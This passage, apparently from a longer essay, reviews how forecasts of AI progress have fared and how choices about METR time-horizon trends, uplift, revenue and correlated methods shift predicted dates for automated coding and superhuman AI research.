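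People have also misjudged how soon AI would become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The forecaster who wrote it had argued a year earlier that AI was not close to matching them.

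### Forecasts that expected too much

AI research began with an optimistic forecast. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a study at Dartmouth College for the following summer. They thought ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Although they didn't expect to solve these problems completely, they still badly underestimated the work involved, and machines took more than 50 years to use language well.

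Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2010 Lee and a friend, Ryan Avent, made a bet about self-driving cars. Lee expected slower progress than Avent did, and he won when the bet came due in March 2026.

The leaders of AI companies have also been too optimistic. Todd calls their error small and says that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year is short, but it can make the wait three times as long as forecast. If a five-year forecast were wrong by the same factor, the wait would be 15 years.

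The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027* described what the project's leaders considered the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. During 2025 they moved their dates later still, as did most other forecasters. Of the people covered by *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only Todd moved to an earlier date that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

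In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues published these changes to their median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of METR's newer data. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new estimate, ten doublings would take 15 months less. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would be automated even sooner. Lifland and colleagues moved the dates slightly earlier again in their next update.

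Good forecasters may revise their estimates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that if forecasters use evidence properly, nobody should be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. But a change of about a year and a half within three months shows that any one date deserves little confidence.

Progress has so far been a little slower than *AI 2027* forecast. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By October Todd put the figure at 70–90% and considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year as of September 2026, when Anthropic's actual annual rate was about $65 billion.

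### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so it can track how the same people change their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

In this survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

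The panel's answers about METR's time horizon are easier to check. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The panel also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' answer is hard to reconcile with their forecast for December. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean the next 2.4-fold increase took at least three years. At a steady seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' date looks too late unless they had reasons to expect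 a sharp slowdown or doubted that anyone could still measure the horizon by then.

Views of AI's wider importance have changed less. The panel rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The spring survey came before AI solved the famous mathematical problems, so the panel's views may have changed since.

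### Test scores and real-world effects

Forecasters have made more varied mistakes about AI's effects on the world than about its test scores. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. However, many people expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

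The same people overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise the rating.

Revenue beat forecasts again in 2026. Superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

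Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models get more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The jobs and output figures support this, but the revenue figures do not. Revenue is probably the better early sign, because customers start paying for a tool long before its effects show up in national statistics, though they may be paying for experiments they later abandon.

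Political and cultural forecasts have been less accurate. Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. But it predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks and that AI would change many people's political opinions, and neither happened as described. *AI 2027* wrongly expected China to centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026. Nardo thinks such matters will increasingly determine how AI develops. If so, a good record on technical questions will become less useful.

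The forecasting record also depends on which questions were asked. Organisers often ask about test scores because they are easy to check. About half of the AI Digest survey concerned tests related to AI research. It is harder to judge whether AI has become a useful colleague, so forecasts about that are rarely scored, even though it is what most people want to know.

Scoring forecasts early adds another bias. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold, and the institute could score those predictions because AI succeeded in 2025. If AI had kept failing, the question would still be open, and people who had expected success in 2028 would not yet have been wrong. Early results therefore include many events that came sooner than expected and few that are running late. This bias does not explain the misses on MATH and MMLU, because those questions had fixed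 dates.

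## How the choice of trend changes the date

Forecasters who work from the same measurements still arrive at dates years apart, often because of choices they made before drawing any curve. The leading time horizon was about 16 hours in spring 2026. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, and log₂ 125 is just under seven doublings. How long seven doublings take depends on which of METR's trend lines one extends:

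| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Wait from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 on (170 tasks) | 3.6 months | 25 months | June 2028 |
| 2023 on (228 tasks) | 4.3 months | 30 months | November 2028 |
| 2019 on (either set) | 6.5 months | 45 months | February 2030 |

The date also depends on whether a forecast starts from the fitted line or from the newest model. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) stands by its original forecast that the long-run trend would reach a one-month horizon in 2030. A forecast that starts from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 and keeps the same slow doubling time reaches one month in early 2028, because the newest models are well above the old line.

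### Which choices matter most

The next table changes one choice at a time from a baseline of a 16-hour start, a target of one working year, 50% success and a doubling every 4.3 months.

| Choice | Options | Wait in months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for real work | None, or hundredfold | 30 or 59 | 29 |
| Years fitted (228 tasks) | 2024 on, or 2019 on | 20 or 45 | 25 |
| Target | One working month, or three working years | 15 or 37 | 22 |
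| Success rate | 50%, or 80% | 30 or 40 | 10 |
| Shape of the curve | Constant doubling time, or each doubling 10% shorter | 30 or 22 | 8 |
| Errors in the human task times | Ignored, or the largest correction METR thinks possible | 30 or 36 | 6 |

The order depends partly on how wide a range one allows. A hundredfold discount is pessimistic. The 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI adds 22 months, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at two- or threefold, which adds four to seven months. The same essay estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times longer than METR's. For those tasks, a year-long horizon would be only 11 months away. METR's January note reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on vision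 than on software tasks. So the date can move by about four years depending on the kind of work.

Nobody has a clean way to choose which years to fit. A trend line starting in 2019 gives weight to GPT-2, which has little in common with today's agents, while one starting in 2024 depends on a handful of models. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every 6.5 months after that, the wait would be 36 months. The fit from 2023 on, which gives a wait of 30 months, seems a reasonable compromise.

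Long targets pose a different problem because nobody has defined them. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no exchanges with a person, so results on them cannot settle the question.

The 80% row uses METR's figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but "80% success" can mean succeeding 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from those of that length. The second is harder to achieve because some tasks are much more difficult than others that take people equally long. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data by treating METR's tasks like exam questions of varying difficulty. It finds that requiring 80% success instead of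 50% delays the one-month horizon by five months under the first meaning and 25 months under the second. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model also used the second meaning, yet gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's rather than much shorter ones. The delay from requiring 80% success is therefore much less certain than the table suggests.

Comparing AI with people instead of a fixed success rate also changes the doubling time. People, too, fail more often at longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the essay forecasts human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. But this measure must rise steeply as AI catches up with people at every task length,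 because the model's success curve then stops crossing the testers' curve. The measure also depends on how often the testers failed, and METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Statistical details change the date least. In a March analysis, METR (2026) tried about ten other ways to turn Claude Opus 4.6's results into a horizon. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, which adds less than three months to the wait. Errors in the human task times could mean that the leading models' horizons are overestimated by more than this. METR could not rule out a 60% reduction, which is still only 1.3 doublings.

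These choices also compound, because a stricter target requires more doublings and a slower trend makes each one take longer. Someone who requires a one-month horizon at 50% success and fits the trend to models from 2024 on would expect it in about ten months, or spring 2027. Someone who requires three years at 80%, applies the hundredfold discount and uses the trend from 2019 would expect it in 113 months, or late 2035. Both accept METR's measurements and assume steady exponential growth.

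The shape of the curve matters much more for more distant targets. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the measurements, and all four matched them about equally well. Compared with the exponential, an accelerating curve brought the one-month horizon forward by ten months and a 125-year horizon forward by 31 months. The fourth shape, which has a ceiling, almost never reached either horizon. METR pointed out in its January note that changing only how much easier or harder each doubling gets in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2050.

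### Other quantities to extend

The AI Futures Project looked beyond time horizons in its August 2026 update, partly because of that sensitivity and partly because nobody still knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to AC. The project added two more quantities, uplift in coding and company revenue, and in November it also used the share of research tasks that AI has taken over.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software and rises steadily enough to extrapolate. The project put the leading score at 161 in August, growing by 15 points a year. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, seven doublings require 35 points, which would take 28 months at that rate. This is close to the 30 months above, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the five-point rule was drawn from METR's horizons. No score on the index obviously corresponds to the ability to automate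 research, so the project mostly uses it as a scale for plotting other things.

**Uplift.** This comes closest to what AC means, because a company that would sooner lose its engineers than its AI must be getting an enormous speed-up from it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the project assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's August estimates were a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for AC:

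wait = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The formula is very sensitive to present uplift, because subtracting one magnifies small differences. The low end of METR's trial results, 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, would make the wait 44 months. The average answer from Anthropic's staff in spring was 4, which would make it 13 months. Changing this one disputed number therefore moves the date by 31 months, more than anything in the table above.

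The growth rate is also uncertain. The uplift estimate in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the first survey took the median of a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code and the second reported a geometric mean. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

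**The share of tasks automated.** Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research and development AI does at various levels of independence. Such a chart tracks the milestone directly and has a clear endpoint, but the last few per cent may matter more than the rest. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, uplift cannot exceed 10, and an uplift of 20 requires AI to do 95% of the work. The project's full model uses an S-curve for the share of coding tasks automated and sets its ceiling above 100%, because with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always keep some important tasks and AC would never arrive.

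Revenue is harder to inflate than survey answers, and it depends on real work instead of test tasks. Todd argues that prices probably understate the value of AI because open-source competitors hold them down. But revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and how many chips it sets aside for customers, neither of which brings automated research closer.

Totals can also mislead, because a total can grow faster each year even when none of its parts does. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows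 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### Revenue growth carried too far

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026. If it grew tenfold each year, it would reach $650 billion in September 2027, $6.5 trillion in 2028 and $65 trillion in 2029. Around May 2029 it would pass $31 trillion, which was roughly the annual output of the United States in January 2026, according to a chart described in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

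Faster economic growth would not make the extrapolation plausible. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. In that scenario, American output reaches about $44 trillion in January 2030, but Anthropic's revenue would reach $140 trillion if its trend continued. Revenue could in principle exceed national output, because Anthropic also sells abroad and output excludes what firms buy from one another, but no company could plausibly take in three times as much as the country produces.

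Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the pace in the first row of this section's opening table. Revenue growth at that pace looks absurd after three years because everyone knows roughly how large an economy is. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on time horizons, so the same pace doesn't look any stranger at the end of a METR chart than at the beginning. There may be no such limit nearby, but the chart's straight line isn't evidence for or against one.

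It is sensible to extrapolate the revenue trend only over short periods. Revenue could conceivably grow tenfold once more, but not three more times. The AI Futures Project estimates that it is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year and expects growth to slow soon. Even that rate, if it continued, would take Anthropic's revenue past the present size of the American economy between late 2029 and mid-2030.

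### The August forecasts

In August the project's time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became slightly more confident. The three forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement, assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows. Lifland and colleagues published these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
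|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians differ by 26 months, though all three forecasters used the same model and discussed the same evidence. Much of the difference comes from how much each trusts the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had been glad to do with the previous model. Halstead thought a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo mostly kept the model's estimate but moved it a month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*. That pace would put AC in mid-2027.

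### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic overturned these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. They base this on METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold overall speed-up and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6 for METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Dividing 1.9 by the pace without AI, 1.18, would give 1.6 instead of 1.7.

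Even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. A rough calculation helps explain why. If Redwood Research is right about how weakly faster staff work speeds up overall progress, staff would have to work about 3.4 times as fast to produce a speed-up of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August figures implied an uplift of only about 2.5 by November, and for coding alone. Others had expected even less. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

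So either AI helps research more than the model assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. The project mostly took the first view and used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the project's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
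| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The project got it by running its model with many different settings and keeping only the runs that matched METR's result. At most a few per cent of Kokotajlo's August runs would have matched, and in those runs AI speeds up research unusually quickly. The project therefore based its forecast on a model that had just failed to predict the present. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the runs that matched only the November figure typically had faster growth.

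The methods that simply extend a trend are less fragile. Most of them leave out any further acceleration from AI, and including it would make their dates earlier. But any faults in the trend carry over to the date. The mid-2028 date, for instance, depends on the same kind of staff reports that METR considers very weak evidence.

All the forecasters moved their forecasts for SAR to 2027. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

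### What agreement between trends is worth

Five of the six methods put SAR in the second half of 2027 or close to it, which looks like strong support. How much it adds depends on whether the methods could go wrong separately. If *n* estimates each have a typical error *σ*, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, then

typical error of the average = *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

Suppose five methods are each typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by 5.4 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 11 months, hardly better than a single method. Adding a hundred more methods with the same correlation would not bring that below 10.7 months.

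The November methods probably resemble the second case. Most rely on figures from Anthropic, whether through METR's study, the company's own chart or its employees' impressions. If Anthropic's recent progress is a temporary jump, most of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

Another weakness of the August agreement is that Kokotajlo chose the settings for all three methods, so his general sense of how near AC was could have shaped each of them. The project team admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his settings for it. Despite the agreement between the methods, the forecasts moved by a year or more within three months.

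RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined the same question across the whole field in its April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. It found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, and treated their agreement as stronger evidence than any one of them alone. That is reasonable for the direction of the change, but the people behind all three read the same benchmark results and company announcements, so much of the shared movement may come from the same information.

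The review is more cautious about the dates. Few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates, and outsiders have rarely tested the most influential models. Differing definitions explain only part of the spread in predicted dates, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. RAND recommends following several imperfect indicators at once, and wants forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

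Even indicators from independent institutions would depend on investment in AI, as every quantity in this section does. RAND's own analysis largely assumes that this investment will continue on its present course. If investors stopped paying for more data centres, growth in time horizons, ECI scores, uplift and revenue would probably all slow within a year or two of each other, and the methods that had produced a date of 2027 would all have been too early.
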